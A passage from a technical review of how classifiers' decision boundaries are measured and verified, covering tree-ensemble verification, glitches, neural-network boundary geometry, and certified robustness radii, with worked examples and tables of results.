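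This method can be slow. Chen and colleagues ran it on boosted trees for several public datasets. It took about a hundredth of a second per input for a small breast-cancer model, but 68 minutes per input for a model trained on HIGGS, a large physics dataset.

One shortcut is to let the whole-number variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The result is still a valid lower bound on the distance, but usually a loose one. In the example, p₁ = 0.75 is enough to bring the total up to zero. If a quarter of a test counts as a quarter of the distance, the bound is only 0.025 instead of 0.10. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, this shortcut gave bounds well below the true distance and saved little time on the larger models.

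### Overlapping boxes and cliques

Chen and colleagues found a better compromise by using the geometry of the boxes. A set of leaves, one from each tree, matters only if a single input can reach all of them at once, which means that their boxes share a point. For boxes with sides parallel to the axes, it is enough to check them two at a time: if every pair of boxes overlaps, then all of them share a common region. (Other shapes lack this property. Three circles can overlap in pairs and leave a gap in the middle.)

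This can be treated as a graph problem. Each node is a leaf whose box comes within ε of the input, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. With K trees, a clique of K leaves, meaning a set in which every pair is joined, is a combination that some input within ε can reach. The label can change if and only if the leaf values in one of these cliques add up to a total on the other side of zero.

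Listing all the cliques takes exponential time in general. If n is the largest number of leaves in a tree and d is the number of features, Chen and colleagues bound the time by

$$\min\{\,O(n^K),\; O((2Kn)^d)\,\}$$

When the number of features is small and fixed, the second term grows only polynomially with the number of trees, but with hundreds of features it is too large to be useful.

Larger models need an approximation. The verifier splits the trees into small groups, lists the cliques within each group, takes the worst total for each group, and adds these totals to get a bound. The bound ignores conflicts between groups, so the verifier can report a label change that isn't possible but cannot miss a real one. Merging groups and repeating the calculation tightens the bound until it is exact, and the user can stop at any stage.

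For (0.51, 0.40) with ε = 0.02, merging T1 and T2 is enough to prove that the label cannot change. T1's leaf for x₁ ≤ 0.50 and T2's leaf for x₁ > 0.52 do not overlap, so the lowest total for the pair is 0 instead of −2. Adding T3's +0.5 makes the lowest total positive.

The table gives some of the average L∞ distances and times per input that Chen and colleagues measured on boosted trees with ordinary training.

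| Dataset | Nearest change found by attack | Exact distance | Clique lower bound | Time, exact | Time, clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| MNIST digits | 0.070 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.14 s |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

The averages are over 500 inputs, or 50 where the exact method was very slow. The clique bound is at least about two-thirds of the true distance in every row, and computing it takes a small fraction of the exact method's time.

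The attack column shows that testing without proof can make a model look far more stable than it is. On the webspam model, the attack found label changes at an average distance of 0.027, about 35 times the true average distance to the nearest change.

The exact distances are also very small. On the digits, 0.011 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary greyscale image. Tree ensembles need not have boundaries this close to their inputs, because the distance depends partly on how they are trained. A training method that chooses each threshold by its performance under worst-case changes raised the average distance on the digits to 0.264, although on HIGGS it raised the distance only from 0.0028 to 0.0084.

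### Ensembles built to be checked

Another way to avoid the hardness is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. Calzavara and colleagues propose large-spread ensembles, in which any two thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are more than 2ε apart.

A feature can move by at most ε in either direction, so the values it can reach span 2ε. In a large-spread ensemble that span cannot contain thresholds from two trees, so changing a feature can affect at most one tree. Changes that flip different trees therefore use different features, and an attacker can combine them without conflict. The trees T1 and T2 have thresholds 0.02 apart, so the example counts as large-spread only for ε below 0.01.

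This lets the verifier check a label by sorting changes by size. Suppose 101 trees vote and the majority wins. The verifier finds the smallest change that flips each tree, which is the easy single-tree problem, and selects the 51 smallest of these changes. Because they affect separate features, the L∞ size of the combined change is the size of the largest one. If that is more than ε, or if fewer than 51 trees can be flipped at all, no change within ε can flip the label. For m trees with N nodes in total, the running time grows as N + m log m.

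Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. Calzavara and colleagues found that every pair of trees in their random forests broke the rule, apparently because the trees reused the same thresholds on a few important features. Their training method therefore starts with an ordinary forest, selects trees that conflict as little as possible, and pushes the remaining thresholds apart.

They compared the results with ordinary forests of 101 trees. On images of the digits 2 and 6, both kinds were 99% accurate. With ε = 0.015, the large-spread forest was correct and stable on 94% of test images, and the ordinary one on between 62% and 72%. The ordinary forest's result is a range because its verifier ran out of time on 166 images, even with ten minutes for each. The new method checked the whole test set in 129 seconds.

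Moving thresholds can also discard useful information. On the malware dataset REWEMA, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% at the same ε, although the share of inputs whose labels were both correct and stable rose from 78% to 88%. Whether the added stability justifies the lost accuracy depends on how many attackers the system faces, because users who aren't attacked only get a less accurate detector.

Boosted trees complicate matters because the trees do not have equal votes. An attacker may have to choose between a small change that shifts the score slightly and a larger one that shifts it a lot. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues show in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that this choice disappears under L∞, where changing one feature does not reduce how much the others can change. The verifier can therefore take the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree and add up the effects, in time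 proportional to the size of the ensemble. Under L1, L2 and L0 (the number of features changed), changes to all features count toward a single limit. Choosing the best combination then resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items under a weight limit, and they prove that the problem is still NP-hard.

Boosting seems to remove much of the loss in accuracy. On webspam, the large-spread and ordinary boosted ensembles both reached 99% accuracy when the attacker's changes were measured in L∞. At ε = 0.0008, the large-spread model was correct and stable on 96% of test inputs. For the ordinary model, a verifier with ten seconds per input could only place the figure between 61% and 97%. These guarantees apply only to the newly trained model, so a bank that already uses an ordinary ensemble learns nothing about that ensemble by training a large-spread one.

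### Glitches

All the methods so far start from a given input. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, instead search the whole input space for a particular kind of oscillation in the label. Their example is a college that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. A single change of label between 8.6 and 8.65 might be the pass mark, but a change back by 8.7 is much harder to justify.

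A glitch consists of three inputs, x⁻, x and x⁺, that differ in only one feature i, with x in the middle. The score has to rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its magnitude is the size of the smaller jump divided by the distance between the outer inputs, and the triple is an α-glitch if

$$\frac{\min\{\,|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\; |f(x)-f(x^+)|\,\}}{|x_i^+ - x_i^-|} \;\ge\; \alpha$$

In the three-tree example, the total rises by 2 and then falls by 2, and the outer inputs can be just over 0.02 apart. The magnitude is therefore just under 2/0.02 = 100. For two-class models, Chandra and colleagues also use a simpler version, in which the outer inputs are within ε of each other and share a label that the middle input does not have.

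A model whose score only rises with a feature cannot have a glitch in that feature. If a model's score never changes faster than L per unit of input, its glitches have a magnitude of at most L/2, because the middle input is always within half the total distance of one of the outer two. Tree ensembles have no such limit because their scores change in jumps.

In a tree ensemble, a glitch requires two thresholds on the same feature, one between x⁻ and x and another between x and x⁺. If no threshold lay between two of the inputs, they would reach the same leaf in every tree and get the same score. Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds belong to different trees, but they prove only that the thresholds differ. A single tree that tests x₁ ≤ 0.50 and then x₁ ≤ 0.52 can produce a glitch.

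Finding glitches is also NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four tests deep. The proof again starts from 3-SAT. Each of the m clauses becomes a subtree of depth three that outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. This subtree is copied into two trees, each of which first tests an extra feature r. At low values of r only the first copy is active, at middle values neither is, and at high values only the second is. If some assignment makes every clause true, then under that assignment the trees' total output goes from m to 0 and back to m as r rises; otherwise the total never exceeds m − 1. A large enough glitch in r therefore exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together.

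Like finding the distance to the boundary, finding glitches is hard in the worst case but can still be feasible in practice. Chandra and colleagues' tool, Vikriti, extends the earlier integer program with three copies of the variables, one for each input in the glitch. It found glitches in almost every model they examined, including ensembles of several hundred trees. The search for the largest glitch reached its 5,000-second limit on five of the 15 models, so those models may contain larger glitches than Vikriti reported.

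The most striking case is a model that predicts whether a breast mass is malignant from measurements of cells under a microscope. One measurement, mean concave points, is roughly the number of dents in the cells' outlines, and higher values usually point towards cancer. With every other feature fixed, the model behaved as follows.

| Mean concave points | Model output |
|---|---|
| 0.05069 | 0.7999 |
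| 0.05259 | 0.2945 |
| 0.0539 | 0.7126 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the prediction changes from malignant to benign and back as the measurement rises by about 0.003. Three oncologists independently confirmed this was an anomaly.

That is good evidence of a fault in the model, but not of a danger to any particular patient. The fixed features include a standard error of −0.6 for the cell radius, and a standard error cannot be negative, so no real patient could have these measurements. The solver could assign any value to each feature. Vikriti also allows a search within chosen ranges, and limiting each feature to possible values would be a sensible first step before showing a glitch to a doctor. The same behaviour might well occur at realistic values, but this example does not establish that.

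### Which label changes does the training data explain?

Chandra and colleagues also tried to separate suspicious label changes from expected ones. They searched for violations of local robustness around test inputs and classified each violation by the labels of the training inputs within ε. A violation is anticipated if two of those training inputs have different labels, since the label then has to change somewhere nearby. It is unanticipated if there are at least two training inputs and they all have the same label, and inconclusive if there are fewer than two.

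Chandra and colleagues' main example was a model trained on the ijcnn1 benchmark. With ε = 0.004, they found 258 violations around 2,200 test inputs, of which 35 were anticipated, 137 were unanticipated and 86 were inconclusive. They take this as a sign that robustness checks may raise many false alarms, but only 14% of this model's violations were anticipated. Other models support their claim much better.

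| Model | ε | Anticipated | Unanticipated | Inconclusive | Glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1, robust training | 0.004 | 35 | 137 | 86 | 34 |
| ijcnn1, ordinary training | 0.004 | 133 | 217 | 46 | 31 |
| Webspam, robust training | 0.004 | 0 | 333 | 128 | 0 |
| Webspam, ordinary training | 0.004 | 10 | 96 | 19 | 72 |
| Diabetes, robust training | 0.036 | 389 | 2 | 1 | 23 |
| Diabetes, ordinary training | 0.004 | 349 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
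| Breast cancer, robust training | 0.278 | 190 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Breast cancer, ordinary training | 0.067 | 104 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| "Binary" benchmark, robust training | 0.004 | 784 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Binary" benchmark, ordinary training | 0.004 | 2,341 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

For the breast-cancer model with robust training, ε is 0.278, more than a quarter of a feature's full range. Patients that far apart are not near-identical in any useful sense, so it is no surprise that some have different diagnoses. But a large ε cannot explain the results in the last two rows or those for the diabetes model with ordinary training, where ε is only 0.004.

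Those small-ε rows are puzzling. Under the stated definition, nearly every violation in the diabetes model with ordinary training would need two training patients with opposite diagnoses, both within 0.004 of the test patient across eight features. That is a lot of very close pairs. The webspam figures also fit badly with those of Chen and colleagues, who found an average distance of 0.00076 for their webspam model with ordinary training. That average means fewer than one input in five can be as far as 0.004 from a label change, so a search at ε = 0.004 should find violations around most inputs. Chandra and colleagues report 125 around 9,900 inputs, using a model they took from Chen and colleagues. Perhaps the two groups scaled the features differently. Until someone reconciles the figures, the table is better evidence that the share of anticipated violations varies widely than it is of the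 share for any one model.

The classification is also rough. If two training inputs nearby have different labels, a boundary belongs somewhere in the area, but the model may have put it in the wrong place. An unanticipated violation may also be legitimate if the few training inputs nearby miss a real change in label.

Glitches are rarer than violations in every row, so a person would have fewer of them to examine. They are not always errors. Chandra and colleagues show one on ijcnn1 where the training labels also change back and forth. Searching only for glitches would also miss a single misplaced boundary, because it changes the label only once.

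### Counting sensitive regions

One glitch or one pair of inconsistent inputs shows that a fault exists, but not how widespread it is. Naik and colleagues try to measure its extent with a tool called XCount. The user picks some features, such as age or sex, and asks how often changing those features alone makes a large difference to the score.

Because an ensemble's score is constant in each cell, XCount can count cells instead of inputs. A cell is sensitive if another cell is at most d thresholds away on the chosen features, matches it on all the others, and has a score that differs by more than a gap G. In the XCount paper's small example, two trees create nine cells. With d = 1 and G = 80, two of them are sensitive, because they are neighbours with scores of −15 and 70.

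XCount can include cells where the score changes but the label does not. In the three-tree example, suppose x₁ is the chosen feature, d is 1 and G is 1.5. Crossing either threshold on x₁ changes the total by 2, so all six cells are sensitive. But in the upper row, where x₂ is above 0.3, the total is always positive, so the label never changes. The two middle cells are also only 0.02 wide, yet each counts as much as its much larger neighbours.

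Counting is harder than finding a single example, so XCount estimates the count. It stores the trees as decision diagrams, compact graphs that merge repeated parts, and splits the problem according to the possible settings of the chosen features. The same cell can appear in several of these smaller problems, so XCount combines them by random sampling in a way that avoids counting it twice. The user sets the accuracy, and in the experiments the estimate had to be within 10% of the true count with a probability of at least 90%.

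Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems with ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, it solved 1,552, while the best alternative solved 721. Where an exact count was available, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems whose ensembles had more than about 400 distinct thresholds.

They also used the counts to study regularization, a training penalty that discourages needless complexity. On Adult, a dataset of personal records, they trained models at four penalty strengths and counted sensitive cells on a common grid that included the thresholds of all four. Stronger penalties generally led to fewer sensitive cells, with a negligible effect on predictive performance.

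Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on no more than, say, 1% of the input space. Limiting the share of cells would not quite achieve the regulator's aim, because many cells describe combinations of features that no applicant has, while a single cell may contain thousands of people. A model could meet the 1% limit even if all its sensitive cells were in the part of the table where most applicants are.

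## Where the boundaries of neural networks lie

A neural network's boundary can run at any angle and bend, while a tree ensemble's boundary follows the edges of boxes. How the network's boundary bends depends on the activation function, a simple function the network applies at each step of its calculation.

### Flat pieces joined at folds

A network computes its scores in layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant together, and passes the total z through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). A unit is active at an input if z is positive, and inactive otherwise.

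An active unit passes on its total unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. With a fixed set of active units, the network only multiplies and adds, so all inputs that activate the same units share one linear formula, w·x + b, for each class score. Any boundary among those inputs is flat. When a unit switches on or off, the weights in the formula change but the scores do not jump, so the flat pieces on either side meet at a fold.

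Here is a network with two features and two ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2) - 1$$

The sign of the score determines the label. With both units active, the score is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the boundary is the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0). With only the first unit active, the score is x₁ − 1, and the boundary runs straight down from (1, 0). With only the second active, it runs straight left from (0, 1). With neither active, the score is always −1, so there is no boundary.

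When applied to a piecewise-linear network, the distance formula for linear classifiers uses the weights that apply at the input. It treats the flat piece of boundary defined by those weights as if it extended forever, so it can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the network's actual boundary.

| Input | Active units | L2 distance by the linear formula | True L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
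| (0.9, −0.5) | first | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| (0.2, −0.1) | first | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| (3, 0.5) | both | 1.77 | 2.06 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | neither | undefined | 1.41 |

The formula is right at (0.9, −0.5) because every input within 0.10 has the same active unit. At (0.2, −0.1) it overestimates the distance to the boundary, which makes the input look safer than it is. The second unit switches on when x₂ rises above zero, and the resulting sloping segment is closer than the vertical line. At (3, 0.5) the formula measures the distance to a part of the sloping line that isn't on the boundary, since the segment ends at (1, 0). At (−0.5, −0.5) the weights are all zero, so the formula divides by zero.

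We could find the exact distance by finding the nearest boundary point in each pattern and taking the minimum, much as Chen and colleagues go through the leaves of a single tree. Each search is easy, but there are too many patterns to check. One network in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as input and has a single hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit switches on or off across one hyperplane, and 100 hyperplanes in general position in 784 dimensions make 2¹⁰⁰ regions, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion patterns a second would take about 40 trillion years. Many of these patterns never occur in a valid image, and many contain no boundary, but a verifier needs a way to rule out many of them at once.

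### Curved boundaries

Some activation functions, such as tanh, have no kink. A network built from them has a smooth boundary that can curve everywhere, so the linear formula may not be exact in any region.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured how inaccurate the formula can be. They trained a 12-layer network with a smooth activation function to separate ships from planes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Its input was 200 numbers summarizing each image. They then used several optimization programs to search for the nearest input at which the two classes tied.

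For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the linear estimate was about half the shortest distance found. For images further away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. Moving the image in the direction the linear formula gives and checking where the label changed worked much better. On average, this distance was 1.06 times the shortest found, but for 7% of the images, the search left the range of valid images before reaching a boundary.

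The same network shows that a decision region can be connected even when its boundary is close to the inputs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew straight lines between pairs of correctly labelled ship images in the test set, and 89% of the lines stayed inside the "ship" region. They could also connect any two of these images by a path that never left the region, sometimes by passing through other ship images.

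### How close the boundary is in many directions

A single nearby label change doesn't show whether the boundary there is the tip of a narrow spike or part of a broad surface. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* describes an experiment that helps distinguish the two. The researchers took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label. They then repeated the search, each time looking for the shortest such change at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so it has 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions.

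The search found 50 directions to the boundary for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. If the boundary were one flat sheet, the second search would have failed, because every direction at right angles to the shortest route would run parallel to the sheet.

The researchers compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one of the same design. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the training images to make the network more likely to misclassify them, and the network learns to give the altered images their original labels. In this comparison, each alteration had an L2 length of at most 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

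The paper's appendix lists each network's accuracy after changes of various lengths. Dividing each figure by the network's accuracy on unaltered images gives how many of the 100 images kept their label.

| L2 length of the change | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, nearest direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
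| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

For the ordinary network, 98 of the 100 images lie within 0.25 of the boundary. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by about one of the 255 steps in a standard image file. Even in the tenth direction, 89 images change label within 0.25. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* notes that the changes become visible only beyond the 50th direction for this network, and at about the 20th for the adversarially trained one, whose boundary is further away. These are the researchers' own impressions, and testing what people can see needs a different kind of experiment.

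All these distances are upper bounds, which does not weaken the conclusion that the boundary is near.

The boundary might still have been close only along the 50 individual directions, so the researchers also tried random mixtures of them. The boundary was usually close along these mixtures too, and its average distance rose smoothly as the mixtures included more directions. However, the researchers counted only the mixtures that reached the boundary before any colour value left its valid range. In the worst case, only 40% of the mixtures did so for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The averages may therefore understate how far away the boundary is in the rest of the space.

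The paper presents these results as evidence against two older explanations of adversarial examples. One, which it attributes to Szegedy and colleagues, is that they are isolated points, and the other is that they come from sharp protrusions of the boundary. For CIFAR-10 the evidence against both is fairly strong, because isolated points or spikes would leave large gaps between the 50 directions. The results fit better with a view the paper traces to Goodfellow and colleagues, among others, that adversarial examples fill large continuous regions.

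The evidence from handwritten digits is weaker. For more than 95% of the digit images, the search found fewer than 30 directions, and many routes to the boundary left the valid range of brightness. Even on CIFAR-10, 50 directions are under 2% of the 3,072 total. This is compatible with the view of Mickisch and colleagues, who infer from networks' resistance to random noise that the boundary is close in only a "few" directions.

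### How training moves the boundary

Mickisch and colleagues found that the decision boundary moves closer to the training images during most of ordinary training. They used DeepFool to estimate the distance from images to the boundary after each pass through the training data, for networks that classified digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. The average distance jumped after the first pass, then gradually fell. It was still falling late in training, when the networks already made few errors.

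Mickisch and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why the boundary moved closer. Overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training data that do not carry over to new data, doesn't fit well because it should have raised the error on test images, and that error was falling. The networks also weren't too small to keep the boundary at a distance, since adversarial training of the same designs largely prevented this shift.

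In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 images, adversarial training increased the typical distance to the decision boundary from between 0.1 and 0.25 to between 0.5 and 1. However, 28 of the 100 images still changed label within 0.5, the size of the changes used in training. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 91% compared with 95%.

Adversarial training also reduces the boundary's curvature, which is how sharply it bends. A ReLU boundary has zero curvature within each piece and no defined curvature at a fold, so the researchers measured curvature on networks with a smooth activation function. At every boundary point they examined, the surface bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. It bent less in the adversarially trained network, and the difference was larger in the directions where the boundary was closest than in random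 directions.

The researchers repeated the measurements on a second, larger network design. Changing the design made much less difference than changing the training method. They measured curvature on only ten images for the larger design because the calculation required so much computing. Adversarial training also tended to put a wider mix of labels near each image. With the first design, for example, labels became more varied near images of cats but less varied near images of birds and ships.

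### The size of the boundary

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* estimates the size of the boundary, which distances to it don't measure. For a surface in three dimensions, this size would be its area. The method picks random points in a region of the input space and runs a fast adversarial attack on each to check whether the label changes within a tiny distance ε. The layer of points within ε of a surface has a volume of about 2ε times the surface's area, so the share of points with a label change nearby is roughly proportional to the size of the boundary. Because the attack can miss label changes, the estimate is a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

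The researchers applied this to small networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. They varied the rate of dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training, and trained ten networks at each rate. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, the boundary around the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy, but the boundary between the classes generally grew as the dropout rate increased. Non-convolutional networks showed no consistent pattern across datasets, or even across training algorithms.

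The paper's abstract says that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks. This claim is stronger than the results support, since one of the two measures often rose with accuracy. The experiments offer some evidence that accurate image classifiers have less boundary near their training data, but they do not test the competing explanations of adversarial examples.

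### Why random noise seldom reaches a nearby boundary

Suppose noise adds an independent random amount to every feature of an image, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance d, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single random number with standard deviation σ, however many features the image has. The noise changes the label when this number exceeds d, which happens with probability

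$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, Ford and colleagues, 2019) uses this relation to connect a model's error rate in noise with the distance to its decision boundary.

If Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 produces an error rate of 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528, or 39. The noise therefore moves the image about 170 times the distance to the nearest boundary point, yet the label stays the same 99% of the time because almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

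A much lower error rate in noise also implies only a modest improvement in the worst case. If the rate fell from 1% to one in a million, the formula would put the boundary at 0.48, only about twice as far away.

The formula applies to each image separately, but an average error rate of 1% could also arise if one image in 100 failed under any noise and the other 99 never failed. Gilmer and colleagues checked for this in CIFAR-10 models trained on noisy images and found many errors around most of the test images.

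This estimate also depends on the boundary being roughly flat. If the boundary were 50 flat sheets, all at the same distance from the image and at right angles to each other, noise could change the label by crossing any of them. An error rate of 1% would then put each sheet at about 0.35 instead of 0.23, which is still tiny compared with 39. But if the boundary were a sphere centred on the image, the same error rate would put it at a distance of about 39. The error rate in noise therefore can't determine the distance without some evidence about the boundary's shape. Earlier work cited by Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary near natural images is flat in most directions, so a real network's boundary is unlikely to be such a sphere.

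In theory, random noise can also be very effective at making some networks misclassify inputs. In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023), Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues construct a network that labels all its training and test data correctly but is unstable on nearly half of it. One of the network's decision regions is a box, and the unstable inputs are exactly at its corners. From a corner, a small random step stays inside the box only if it goes inward along every feature. With n features, the chance of that is 1 in 2ⁿ.

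They also prove that there is a stable network with the same design, equal accuracy on the same data, and weights that can be almost identical. Training based only on errors on the data cannot distinguish the two networks. The proof uses artificial data, so it shows that such instability is possible but not that it is common.

### When the score gap can stand in for distance

In some models, the score gap ranks inputs roughly by their distance from the boundary, although it does not measure that distance. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the larger score gap is also further from the boundary.

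Margin consistency is provably the exact condition needed to detect fragile inputs from the gap. If a model is margin-consistent, then for any ε some cutoff on the gap perfectly separates the inputs with a label change within ε from those without one. If the gap puts even one pair of inputs in the wrong order, some ε falls between their distances to the decision boundary, and no cutoff can classify both correctly at that ε.

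Real models are margin-consistent only to a degree. Ngnawé and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of inputs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the two models whose gap was a poor guide, τ was 0.28 and 0.43. At 0.28, the gap orders about 36% of pairs wrongly. For the other 30 models, which classified CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes), τ was between 0.68 and 0.85.

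The difference matters in practice. For a warning set to catch 95% of the images that have a label change within 8/255 in L∞, the last column of the table gives the share of the other images it would flag by mistake.

| CIFAR-10 model and warning score | Kendall's τ | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent model, score gap | 0.82 | 13% |
| Weak model 1, score gap | 0.28 | 83% |
| Weak model 1, learned score | 0.57 | 51% |
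| Weak model 2, score gap | 0.43 | 83% |
| Weak model 2, learned score | 0.62 | 33% |

For the two weak models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that used the model's internal features to predict an input's distance to the decision boundary. This learned score helped, but training the network required 5,000 images whose distances they had already estimated.

Robustness does not guarantee margin consistency. Weak model 2 was the third most robust of the 19 CIFAR-10 models, yet its score gap was a poor indicator of which inputs were near the decision boundary. Limiting how fast the scores can change does not guarantee margin consistency either. If the gap can grow by at most 1 per unit of distance from the boundary, an input at distance 1 can have a gap of 0.9 while an input at distance 2 has a gap of 0.5.

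Ngnawé and colleagues suggest why, in most of these models, the gap orders inputs correctly by their distance from the boundary. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier that acts on features computed by the earlier layers. If the weights for the different classes are equally far apart, the gap is proportional to the distance from the boundary in those features. The gap then orders the inputs correctly if the earlier layers scale distances to the boundary by about the same factor everywhere. Their measurements fit this explanation but do not prove it.

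All 32 models were adversarially trained. In an ordinary network almost every image is close to the boundary, and Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that comparing such small distances means much. They also did not test images from other sources.

Deliberate attacks are harder to detect. The warning should catch an image altered just enough to cross the boundary, but an attacker can alter the image further to produce a large gap. Ngnawé and colleagues leave attacks designed to evade the warning for later work. They propose using the gap to decide which inputs to examine with a stronger attack or a formal proof.

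## Proving that no nearby input changes a neural network's label

Researchers can rarely compute the exact distance from an input to a network's decision boundary, but they can bound it. The distance to any input that the network labels differently is an upper bound. If they prove that the label stays the same for every input within some distance, that distance is a lower bound, called the certified radius.

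A network with two features and two ReLU units is small enough to follow by hand:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) - \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1)$$

The sign of the score determines the label. The score is 1 at the origin and 1 − 1.2 − 0 = −0.2 at (0.6, −0.6), so the two points have different labels, and the boundary is at most 0.6 from the origin in L∞ distance.

A search that finds no counterexample gives no bound. Most attacks use the gradient to find the direction in which a small change lowers the score fastest. At the origin both units have a total of exactly zero, and common software treats the gradient of a ReLU as zero at that point, so an attack that starts there never moves, however large an ε the tester allows. Starting from a random nearby point solves the problem for this network, but other counterexamples are harder to find. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks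 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems whose designers planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss.

### Bounding all nearby inputs at once

A proof has to cover infinitely many inputs, so verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single values. Within ε of the origin, x₁ and x₂ both lie between −ε and ε, so x₁ − x₂ lies between −2ε and 2ε. The first unit therefore outputs something between 0 and 2ε, and so does the second. Subtracting both maximums gives

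$$f(x) \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon = 1 - 4\varepsilon$$

This is positive for every ε below 0.25, so interval arithmetic certifies a radius of 0.25. The true distance is between 0.25 and 0.6.

The lower bound is loose because it lets both units reach 2ε together, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂. (Adding up each tree's worst case causes the same trouble in tree ensembles.) Linear relaxation avoids some of this loss by recording how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's total z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

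$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

Let z = x₁ − x₂. Then l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so the line is z/2 + ε. The first unit outputs at most z/2 + ε and the second at most −z/2 + ε. When we add these bounds, z cancels and the sum is at most 2ε, so f(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε. This certifies every ε below 0.5. The score at (0.5, −0.5) is zero, so the true distance to the decision boundary is also 0.5.

Linear relaxation is seldom exact on a real network. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two hidden layers and an S-shaped activation function. One output's true range is 0.127 to 0.392, but the relaxation puts it between 0.039 and 0.495, a range 72% wider. Such errors build up, because an overly wide range in one layer forces looser lines in the next. DualApp estimates the range each unit actually covers, by sampling or gradient descent, and uses the estimate to choose tighter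 lines. The lines still bound the activation function over the wider range, so the proof remains valid.

If a relaxed lower bound is negative, a nearby input may have a different label, or the bound may just be too loose. A verifier that relies on relaxation alone must then return "unknown".

Lipschitz bounds are cruder but easier to reuse. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the score f can change per unit of distance, so the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L from the input x. This is the distance formula for linear classifiers with L in place of the norm of the weights. With several classes, the verifier divides the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score by that gap's Lipschitz constant, then takes the smallest result.

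Multiplying one factor per layer gives a constant with little computation. In the example, a change of 1 in L∞ can alter each unit's total by 2, and the final layer combines two units, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 1/4. The smallest valid constant is 2, which would give the true distance of 0.5, but finding it is hard for a large network. The same constant applies across the whole input space, so certifying another input takes only its scores and a division.

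### Splitting into cases

We can also tighten the interval bound by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs at most 2ε, so f(x) ≥ 1 − 2ε. If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs at most 2ε, which gives the same bound. These cases cover every input, so interval arithmetic now also certifies every ε below 0.5.

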